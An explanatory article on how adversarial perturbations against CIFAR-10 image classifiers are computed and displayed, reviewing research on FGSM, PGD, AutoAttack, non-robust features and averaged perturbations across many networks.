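# What adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 look like, and what their appearance says about the model

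## How a perturbation is computed and displayed

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image is called the adversarial example, and to a person it usually looks like the original. The perturbation (the altered image minus the original) can look like coloured static, the faint shape of an animal, or a grid of squares. Some of the most striking features of such a picture come from the arithmetic of the attack and the software that draws the result, so the picture does not show only what the classifier has learned.

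Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from a larger collection. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 60,000 images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255. An image is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation is another list of the same length. At that size a wheel or an ear covers a few pixels, which limits how much detail any perturbation could show.

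### The gradient as a picture

A classifier turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores, z(1) to z(10), and predicts the class with the highest score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities p(1) to p(10) that add up to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is L(x, y) = −log p(y), where x is the image and y the correct class. The loss rises as the probability of the correct class falls. After training has adjusted the network's weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps those weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

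The guide for doing so is the input gradient, written ∇L, which gives for each of the 3,072 values how fast the loss rises as that value rises. It has the shape of an image, so anyone can draw it as one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient out in terms of the scores, and their expression rearranges to

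∇L(x, y) = Σ p(i) · [∇z(i) − ∇z(y)], summed over every class i except y.

In an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do, the gradient is thus a blend of up to nine pictures. Each picture raises the score of one wrong class relative to the correct one, and wrong classes to which the network already assigns a higher probability get more weight. If a network gives a dog photograph a 9% probability for cat and almost nothing for the other wrong classes, the blend is nearly all "cat minus dog". A targeted attack instead picks one wrong class t and lowers the loss for t. With ship as the target, the direction for the same confidently classified dog is close to "ship minus dog", so the same network and photograph yield a quite different picture.

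The formula can also fail when p(y) is almost exactly one, because every weight in the blend is then almost zero and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Croce and Hein show this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in nearly every entry. Projected gradient descent, the usual attack, was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions. This is a case of gradient masking, where a model seems robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker. A drawing of such a gradient would be mostly blank because the computer stores numbers with limited precision.

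### One step, many steps, and two ways of measuring size

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Every value moves up or down by the same amount ε, the budget. A budget of this kind limits the largest change to any single value, a measure called the L-infinity norm. In an early CIFAR-10 test, the method made a convolutional network of the time misclassify 87.15% of test images at ε = 0.1, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. (The images had gone through preprocessing that rescaled their values, so 0.1 does not mean a tenth of the brightness range.)

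Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π pulls every value back inside the budget. On CIFAR-10 they set the budget to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, written 8/255. They used 7 steps of 2 levels for adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed against the current model, and 20 steps for their hardest test. Each run began at a random point inside the budget.

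The other common budget limits the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, give a form of PGD that covers both: step in whichever direction raises the loss fastest for a given length, with length measured by the budget's own norm. For L2 that direction is the gradient itself, scaled to length one:

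xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₂ )

In this case, if the perturbation exceeds the allowed length, Π scales it down by a single factor. In both versions Π also keeps pixel values within the valid range.

The two standard CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The L2 budget is much tighter overall, but it lets an attacker change individual values by more than 8/255. With brightness running from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value. The attacker could instead use it to change 254 values by the full 8/255, or a single value by half the brightness range.

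### What a sign step does to the picture

A linear model shows the difference between a sign step and an L2 step. Suppose the input has four values, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, and the attacker wants to raise the score. The gradient is then the list of weights. The table compares a sign step that changes each value by 8 levels with an L2 step of the same L2 length, 16 levels.

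| Value | Weight | Sign step | L2 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | +8 | +12.8 |
| 2 | −3.0 | −8 | −9.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | +8 | +0.3 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −8 | −0.3 |

The sign step raises the score by 57.6. The third and fourth values contribute only 1.6 of that, less than 3%, but they fill half the picture and look as strong as the first two. In the L2 step they almost vanish. The L2 step raises the score by 80, but it moves the first value by nearly 13, which exceeds an L-infinity limit of 8.

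Suppose a linear classifier has one weight for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. 100 of the weights form a shape and have size 1, while the other 2,972 have size 0.01 and haphazard signs. The picture of the sign step is 97% speckle, and the speckle contributes about 23% of the step's total effect on the score. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this accumulation of small changes. With n weights of average size m, a sign step moves the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. In the L2 step for the same classifier, the speckle contributes about 0.3% of the effect and the shape stands out clearly.

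Goodfellow and colleagues published an example that uses handwritten digits from MNIST rather than CIFAR-10. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s and showed its weights next to the signs of those weights. The sign picture is the most damaging perturbation possible under an L-infinity budget, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They described it as "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having to do with 3s and 7s. The classifier is linear, so hidden complexity in the model can't explain this. A sign picture that looks like noise is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on noise, and an L2 picture of the same model is an obvious check.

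### Starting points and budgets

With PGD, the values can fall anywhere between −ε and +ε. A value ends at or near one of those limits if its gradient keeps the same sign from step to step. If the sign keeps flipping, the value stays near its random starting point, so some of the starting noise remains in the final picture.

The perturbation PGD finds depends heavily on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses fell in a narrow band, but the angles between pairs of endpoints were close to 90 degrees, about what one would expect of unrelated directions. Two perturbations of the same image can therefore produce about the same loss on the same network and still differ in most of their specks. They may share a weak pattern, but a single picture isn't enough to separate that pattern from the effects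 of the random start.

The size of the budget also affects the perturbation's pattern, not only its contrast. When the budget is very small, the loss is almost linear, and the perturbation follows the gradient at the original image. As the budget grows, PGD recomputes the gradient at images it has already altered, and its steps change direction. Mądry and colleagues found that larger perturbations correlated less with the original gradient, and that some pointed partly against it.

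Helland and VanHoudnos attacked a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, with ship as the target class, on two networks of the same design. They ran the attack separately at each of a series of growing budgets. As the budget grew, the image made with the adversarially trained network gradually turned into something people recognise as a ship, while the one made with the network trained on unaltered images remained a noisy bird. At the smallest budgets, a viewer would find it much harder to tell the two apart. At very large budgets the comparison loses its meaning because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every value by more than half the brightness range can turn any image uniformly grey.

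A perturbation of 8/255 is hard for people to notice, but *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a standard attack at this budget changes test images so much that even simple algorithms can detect nearly all of the altered images.

### Scoring a model: transfer, AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers measure the effect of these attacks by robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation the budget allows. Nobody can check every perturbation for a realistic network, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack may lower. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified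 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

An attacker without access to a network can compute perturbations on another one and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also work on the first. Against the same network, 7-step perturbations computed on an independently trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%. Those computed on a copy trained in the standard way reduced it only to 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images.

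Weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is, so Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size automatically. One uses cross-entropy. The other is targeted, and its loss is a ratio of differences between scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't weaken the attack. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses square patches and no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the sequence on 49 published models without random components, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower than originally claimed.

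The standard AutoAttack evaluation runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. This is sensible for scoring, but a gallery of the results can mix the outputs of methods that tend to produce different-looking perturbations. To compare how two models' perturbations look, it is better to run a single attack with the same settings on both.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, with the budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 given above. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, because these features often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. In a version whose newest entries date from 2024, a standardly trained network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust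 accuracy, and the top entry has 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

### Drawing the result

A perturbation contains negative numbers, and a screen can't show those. The usual remedy is to add a mid-grey, so that grey stands for no change, lighter for an increase and darker for a decrease. At a budget of 8/255 this alone gives values between roughly 120 and 136, which looks like a blank grey tile. So whoever makes the figure also multiplies the perturbation:

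drawn value = 127.5 + k · change, with the change counted in brightness levels.

Multiplying by a k of around 16 makes a change of 8 levels fill the whole range. In a one-step sign perturbation, each colour channel is then either fully off or fully on, so a pixel can take one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. The brightly coloured specks common in figures in this field appear where the signs in the three channels disagree, and they are vivid because k is large. With k at 4, the same perturbation looks like a mild pastel grain.

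Other display conventions distort the perturbation in different ways. Showing only the absolute value of each change turns a one-step sign perturbation into a flat tile, because every change has the same size. Stretching each perturbation to fill the available range makes tiny and huge ones look equally strong, and in an L2 perturbation one extreme value can push everything else towards grey. Saving the altered image in an 8-bit format rounds changes smaller than half a level to zero. With an L2 budget of 0.5, where a typical change is about 2 levels, this can erase much of the fainter structure.

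Parts of the original photograph can also be visible in the perturbation. A pure white pixel cannot get brighter, so an attack that respects the valid range leaves it unchanged or darkens it. A white sky behind an airplane may therefore appear in the perturbation as a more uniform region with an airplane-shaped edge. If a figure shows the adversarial example instead of the perturbation, the viewer sees the whole original with the change added to it.

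CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, which is small on a printed page, and the way they are enlarged affects how a perturbation looks. Some software turns each pixel into a crisp square, which makes every picture look blocky. Other software blends neighbouring pixels, which turns sharp speckle into soft blobs in which readers may see shapes.

### Three descriptions, and how far to trust them

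Three terms cover most of what people report seeing in perturbations. A perturbation is noise-like if viewers can't name any shape, object part or regular pattern in it. It is interpretable if people recognise features of a class in it, usually the class the model predicts for the perturbed image. It is block-patterned if it consists of squares, stripes or a repeating grid with sharp borders. The finest such pattern is a checkerboard that alternates from one pixel to the next. The pattern must be in the perturbation's values, so the pixel squares visible in any enlarged image don't count.

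Researchers still call a perturbation "interpretable" when people recognise something in it, although the word implies more than that. Helland and VanHoudnos write "human-recognizability" instead, because "interpretability" suggests a model that reveals how it reaches decisions, and they see no clear link between that and a recognisable picture.

All three labels are judgements about pictures, and they depend on what the viewer knows. Helland and VanHoudnos ran targeted attacks without any budget against a standard CIFAR-10 network, starting from random noise. They judged the results unrecognisable, but added that someone who knew the target class could identify some of them in retrospect, such as the bird and the boat. The same picture could therefore be called noise-like without its caption and interpretable with it. Until someone measures something, such as how often people name the right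 class without a caption or how a second network responds to the perturbation, the label is only an impression of one picture made with one set of choices.

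## Standard training: noise-like perturbations with and without class information

PGD usually produces a noise-like perturbation when it attacks a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Much early research treated adversarial examples as accidents caused by the high dimension of images or by chance fluctuations in the training data. If that were the whole explanation, the perturbations should be useless for recognising ordinary photographs. In 2019 a group at MIT tested this by training a second network on images whose labels matched only the perturbations added to them.

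### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, started from a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, which they had trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. The experiment then ran as follows:

1. For each training image, pick a target class.
2. Run a targeted PGD attack on the ResNet-50, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 steps, so that it assigns the image to the target class.
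3. Throw away the true label and label the altered image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images with their true labels.

The new training set would look mislabeled to a person. A photograph that plainly shows a dog might be labeled "ship", and its only connection to ships is a change too small to notice.

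In one of two versions, the group drew each target class at random, so the visible content of an image had no relation to its label. The new network still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

In the other version, each class got the label of the next class in the list, so cats were labelled "deer", dogs "frog", and trucks, at the end of the list, "airplane". The visible content now predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would be wrong at test time, calling every dog a frog. Ilyas and colleagues found that, averaged over the classes, the network still gave the true label for 43.7% of unaltered test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%.

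The test images contain no perturbations, yet the new network recognised many of the ships in them. The static must therefore contain, at very low contrast, patterns that also occur in real photographs of ships. If it had contained only patterns that move the first ResNet-50's scores but never occur in such photographs, the new network would have learned to detect those patterns and failed to recognise ordinary ships.

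In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), the experimenters perturbed and relabelled CIFAR-10 images in a similar way, then removed every image of a cat before training a network. The network could still classify ordinary photographs of cats, but it failed on frogs. The attack had turned cats into "frogs", so removing the cats had removed every image labelled as a frog. The network was more likely to classify a frog as a truck, the label the perturbed frog images had carried.

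Eric Wallace, a researcher who commented on the 2019 experiment, suggested that the new network might have merely copied the old one, through a process known as distillation. The original group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that the result also holds when the new network has a different architecture, so it can't be a copy of the old network's weights. They added that if the new network learned features from the old one, this is their own hypothesis, because features that didn't help classify ordinary images would produce a network that classified them poorly.

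Of the five architectures trained on the shifted-label images, those that learned most were also the ones to which perturbations from the ResNet-50 transferred best, as one would expect if transfer happens because networks pick up the same faint patterns. What the networks learned also carried over to CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by other researchers, where accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for shifted labels.

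### What a non-robust feature is

Ilyas and colleagues call these faint patterns non-robust features, and they define the term for a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. It is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label,

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

and it is γ-robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows,

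E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. It helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

A toy example shows why such a feature can dominate a perturbation. Each "image" consists of two independent, normally distributed values, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.2.

| | First value | Second value |
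|---|---|---|
| Averages for the two classes | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness after the worst change | 0.57 | −0.71 |
| Weight in the best linear classifier | 1 | 10 |

The two values are equally good evidence of the class. The second varies on a smaller scale, so the classifier has to give it a larger weight, and a change of 0.2 is enough to move it from the average of one class to the average of the other. An L2 attack moves along the weights, so it changes the second value ten times as much as the first, even though the difference between the classes is ten times larger in the first. A drawing of this perturbation would look nothing like the difference between the classes, although the perturbation consists almost entirely of class information.

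Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general version of this model, with two Gaussian clouds of points, and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the distances that matter in the data and the distance used to define the perturbation budget. Nothing in standard training discourages reliance on the second value, because training only aims to lower the average error, and a faint pattern spread over hundreds of pixels is as useful for that as a tail or a pair of ears.

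### Checking for faint but recognisable cues

The random-target version of the experiment has a loophole, because the attack can leave a weak signal in robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with cats and dogs. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the assigned label is coded the same way, and the attack can move the feature by only 0.1. With random labels, the average product of feature and label starts at zero. The attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label on every image, so the average rises to 0.1, and a network could learn from this signal across the whole training set. With swapped labels, every cat labelled "dog" still has a feature value of 0.9 after the attack, so the average product is −0.9 and the feature still points away from the assigned label.

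Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how large this effect could be. He trained a robust linear model on CIFAR-10 and took its ten features, one for each class, which are simple enough that their robustness within an L2 radius of 0.25 can be proved. He then trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only those ten features. Its accuracy on the ordinary test set was 23.5% when trained on the random-target images and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the shifted-label images.

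Goh describes the first result as at least 23.5 points out of 88. The 88 seems to be a slip, since it matches the accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues report for a nine-class version of ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. Their CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so robust cues could explain a larger share than Goh's wording suggests. But guessing would give 10 of the 23.5 points, and the measurement is a lower bound because a nonlinear classifier might find more. The random-target result therefore partly reflects faint versions of ordinary, robust cues. The 43.7% from the shifted labels is better evidence, though lower, and Goh too considers it plausible that non-robust features account for most of it.

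A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues fits this reading. They repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, whose predictions seldom change within an L2 budget of 0.5. Networks trained on the resulting images reached 25.2% accuracy with random targets, not far from Goh's figure, and 5.8% with shifted labels. In the shifted version, the new network predicted the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content of the images.

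### Faint patterns entangled with visible ones

A non-robust feature could be an artefact of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would look for, such as a camera's noise pattern that happens to correlate with one class. It could also be a small part of something familiar. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that many non-robust features are small parts of familiar things. Their example is the texture of a dog's nose, which is too small to be robust and hard to recognise by itself, but appears where there is a dog. They call such features entangled with the robust ones.

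To test this, they needed images that contained only robust features, which they made with a method from Ilyas and colleagues. The method starts with an unrelated image and alters it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responds to it as it does to a test image x. The altered image gets x's label and, in principle, shares with x only the features that the robust network uses.

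Springer and colleagues then gave these images to a network trained on shifted labels. The robust features it had learned should lead it to wrong answers. If its non-robust features were unrelated artefacts, they would not help, and its accuracy should fall below chance. Instead, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly above the 10% chance level, at 11.1% to 14.3% depending on how robust the network used to make the images was. On a nine-class ImageNet set, where chance is 11.1%, its accuracy was 21.8% to 24.4%.

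The test depends on the altered images having no non-robust features, and more recent work casts doubt on that. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same construction to make a whole training set from a robust network. Standard training on this set gave 21.85% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for standard training on ordinary images and 70.90% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that the resulting network had only 2.0% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

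They then repeated the construction, matching the internal responses of this new network. Images made with the adversarially trained network had looked related to the class in their label, but those made with the new network mostly looked like their unrelated starting images, as they do when a standard network guides the construction. The new network had learned from images with recognisable class content but still relied on patterns that people can't recognise. This result is one of the few pieces of direct visual evidence in the debate.

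Crawford and colleagues conclude that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, which supports the idea of entanglement. But it also means that the network in Springer's test may have been responding to non-robust patterns that the construction had failed to remove. The general idea therefore looks more secure than the particular accuracies. Entanglement would also help to explain why recognisable content can be present in a noise-like perturbation without being visible in it. (Another account appeals to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.)

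Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how broadly non-robust features are useful. They built CIFAR-10 training sets from robust and from non-robust features and used them to train networks with three methods that need no labels: one matches different versions of the same photograph, one fills in missing patches, and one removes added noise. They then used a simple classifier on top of each network to measure what it had learned, as a fraction of what the same method learns from ordinary photographs. The lowest fraction across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Perturbations also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of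 learning.

The first of these results has a milder explanation. Each image in the non-robust training set is a photograph of one class with a faint pattern associated with another. Training without labels does little to make a network learn that pattern, whether or not real photographs contain it. The poor transfer between methods is harder to explain this way. Together, the two results show that the static is a signal for networks trained to predict labels and a much weaker one for networks trained otherwise.

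### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

These results don't show that every adversarial perturbation contains class information. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to construct perturbations without it.

His starting point was that an ordinary targeted attack is bound to pick up some features of the target class along the way. Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient that turns a dog into an "airplane" may well make the picture slightly bluer. Other networks have learned about blue skies too, which suggests a way of filtering such features out. Nakkiran trained one ResNet18 (a smaller relative of the ResNet-50) as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting weights. Writing f for the first network, f₁ to f₁₀ for the others, y for the true class and t for the target, his attack lowers

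L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term pushes f's prediction towards the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct. At the start, those ten assign nearly all their probability to the true class and their gradients are close to zero, so the first steps should be much like ordinary PGD. Once the perturbation begins to mislead the ten as well, the second term grows and counteracts the parts that mislead them, leaving a perturbation that fools only f.

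The table compares the modified attack with ordinary PGD. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255 in L-infinity or 2.5 in L2 (five times the standard L2 budget). The last two columns give the results of Nakkiran's retraining experiment with shifted labels.

| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Transfer to a new ResNet18 | Retrained network gives true label | Retrained network gives shifted label |
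|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified perturbations almost always fool the network they target, but they rarely work on a new network, even one that was not among the ten. A network trained on them learns what a person would learn from the same images, such as that dogs are labeled "frog". Crawford and colleagues replicated both sides of the comparison, getting 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for shifted labels with ordinary perturbations, and 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's kind.

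These effects vary a good deal in size between laboratories. For shifted labels and ordinary attacks, accuracy on unaltered images ranges from 21.9% (Springer and colleagues) to 43.7% (Ilyas and colleagues). So it is well established that perturbations contain a learnable signal, but no single percentage measures how much of it a perturbation contains.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint signal to find. Every image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (every value +1) or all black (every value −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. The task is to classify each image as white or black, but 10% of the labels are wrong.

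The overall brightness of an image determines its class, so a linear classifier that adds up all the values classifies every image correctly, even under any L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels. A perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction on almost all test images. That is a tenth of the size of the noise already in the images and a ninetieth of what the linear classifier can withstand.

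The network becomes vulnerable because it has to fit wrong labels. About 1,000 of the training images are mislabelled, and only the random noise distinguishes a white image labelled "black" from a white image labelled "white". To fit both, the network must give opposite answers to inputs that differ by very little, so its output has to change steeply over tiny distances. After one pass through the training data, the network had learned the brightness rule and was still robust. It became vulnerable later, while fitting the last wrong labels. Nakkiran reports that the effect requires both pixel noise and label noise.

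The data contain no hidden pattern that goes with white or black, so a speckled perturbation that reverses this network's answer can't reflect a subtle property of the classes. But this is a toy problem, and a 10% error rate in the labels is a strong assumption. The squares show that overfitting can produce adversarial examples, but not how many of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 arise that way.

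Nakkiran also used the squares to criticise the formal definition of non-robust features. He considers it empty because, for any robust feature, one can construct another function that agrees with it on all the data but whose output is easy to flip. Even black and white squares therefore have "non-robust features" under this definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition does not quite capture the intuitive idea. They argue that the retraining results are stronger than the definition, because a network that had learned only such artificial functions would not have worked on unaltered images.

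In their reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues agreed with most of what he had found. They clarified that their claim was that useful non-robust features exist and cause some adversarial examples. Others could be bugs, but fixing those bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also pointed out that his perturbations do not transfer to other models and that models do not learn useful features from them, which fits the link between transfer and learnability that their own results on five architectures had suggested. When they added his dataset to their plot of transfer against learnability, it fell on the existing trend line.

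They also argued, less securely, that if PGD leaked only a little of the target class into the image, a retrained network should rely mainly on the visible content. Theirs did not (43.7% true labels against 16.2% shifted ones). But in Nakkiran's own run of ordinary L-infinity PGD, the network relied more on the visible content, by 40.4% to 23.7%. A network's reliance on visible content evidently depends on the attack and the training settings.

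### Whether the two kinds look different

There seems to be no published visual comparison of perturbations with and without class information. Nakkiran reports success rates and accuracies but does not show his perturbations next to ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues print altered images, in which the perturbation is too faint to see, and Crawford and colleagues print histograms, loss surfaces and images from their reconstructed datasets. So nobody has shown whether a viewer could tell the two kinds apart.

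Viewers would probably struggle to tell the two kinds of perturbation apart. In L-infinity, both attacks use the same signed steps and the same budget, so both kinds will contain plenty of speckle, whatever else is in them. If only ordinary perturbations contain a faint shape, it may become visible only when many of them are averaged. A fair comparison would use L2 perturbations of the same photographs with the same targets, shown at the same contrast to viewers who didn't know which were which.

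The two kinds are easy to tell apart by measurement. Crawford and colleagues attacked a network they had trained with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, then applied the same random changes to the adversarial examples. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples kept the target label, but only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% of the latter went back to the true class. A perturbation without class information evidently depends on its exact position and values, which might mean that it has a finer texture, but that is a guess. The same group found that such a perturbation reaches its target label in a narrow, steep-sided dip in the loss, while ordinary perturbations lead to regions where the loss is about as smooth as it is around a normal photograph.

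They also devised a score for individual perturbations. They trained four more networks like the one under attack and measured how far a perturbation moves the four networks' average prediction, relative to the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation has, in effect, changed the image's class for the other networks. A score near 0 means it exploits a peculiarity of one network. They call the low-scoring perturbations adversarial bugs and say the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

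For ordinary targeted PGD on a standard ResNet-50, the score changes sharply with the budget. Among successful attacks, 39.6% scored below 0.1 at 3/255, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the standard budget of 8/255. On this evidence, the static in a typical published figure does contain class information, because PGD tends to find it when the budget is large enough. An attack can succeed without that information, however, as Nakkiran's did 98.6% of the time at the same budget.

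The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but the average L2 change needed to alter the features that networks share was 0.38, the same as after standard training. Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61.

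## Averaged and universal perturbations of standard networks

If the noisy perturbations from a standard network contain class information, removing most of the noise might make some of it visible. Two ways to do this without changing how the network was trained are to average many perturbations of the same photograph and to compute a single perturbation that has to work on many photographs. Both have produced pictures in which people recognise objects, on CIFAR-10 as well as on larger images.

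### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose that an attack on one photograph gives a perturbation with three parts:

v = s + a + e

The part s is the same whichever network the attacker uses. The part a is peculiar to one network. The part e changes each time someone adds a little random noise to the photograph before attacking it. If a and e are independent from case to case and average out to zero, then averaging over M networks, with N noisy copies of the photograph for each, leaves s untouched and reduces the variance of everything else to

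var(a)/M + var(e)/(M·N).

Averaging n fully independent perturbations shrinks the speckle by a factor of √n, so averaging a hundred reduces it tenfold. But perturbations from noisy copies attacked on the same network aren't fully independent, because they share that network's a. The table shows the effect for a shared pattern of size 1, when a and e each have a standard deviation of 5.

| Perturbations averaged | Shared pattern | Remaining speckle |
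|---|---|---|
| 1 network, 1 copy | 1 | 7.1 |
| 1 network, 100 copies | 1 | 5.0 |
| 66 networks, 1 copy each | 1 | 0.87 |
| 66 networks, 100 copies each | 1 | 0.62 |

A pattern seven times weaker than the speckle is invisible in a single perturbation but fairly clear in the last row. Most of this gain in visibility comes from using many networks. Averaging can also combine parts of a shape that appear in different perturbations. If one network's perturbation alters a car's wheels and another's alters its roof, the average contains both changes, though each is fainter.

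Real networks are less independent than this because they learn from the same photographs and often have similar designs. Anything a family of networks has in common remains in the average along with s.

### Objects in the averages

Menn, Feng and Lee (*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, 2022) averaged perturbations across ready-made networks from a public collection, and Menn, Feng and colleagues (*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, 2023) extended the work. Most of their measurements are on ImageNet. They took 200 photographs from 20 classes, made 10 noisy copies of each photograph for each of 270 networks, ran an untargeted attack on every copy, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. Their main attack was the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, at a budget of about 5/255.

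A perturbation from one network looked like noise, but averaging perturbations across networks revealed a negative of the object in the photograph, such as a shark or a frog. For display, the group reversed the sign and matched the brightness and contrast to those of ordinary photographs. They also let the attack push pixel values outside the valid range, so that clipping could not leave traces of the photograph in the perturbation.

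To test whether people could recognise the objects, Menn and colleagues divided the 200 averages into four sets and had twelve people label each set, choosing from the 20 classes. After they dropped the best and worst scores for each set, the average accuracy was 80.7%, where chance was 5%. They did not test people on single perturbations, so there is no human score for comparison. VGG-16, which was not used to make the averages, correctly classified 56.0% of the averages and 5.5% of the single-network perturbations.

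The added noise did not create the shapes. When the group averaged over the 270 networks without it, the objects were still there, though fainter, as one would expect from a tenth as many perturbations. The objects do not depend on gradients either. Square Attack, the random search that changes square patches, also produced recognisable objects after averaging, at a cost of about 27,000 runs per photograph. (The group had removed the stripes with which this attack normally starts.)

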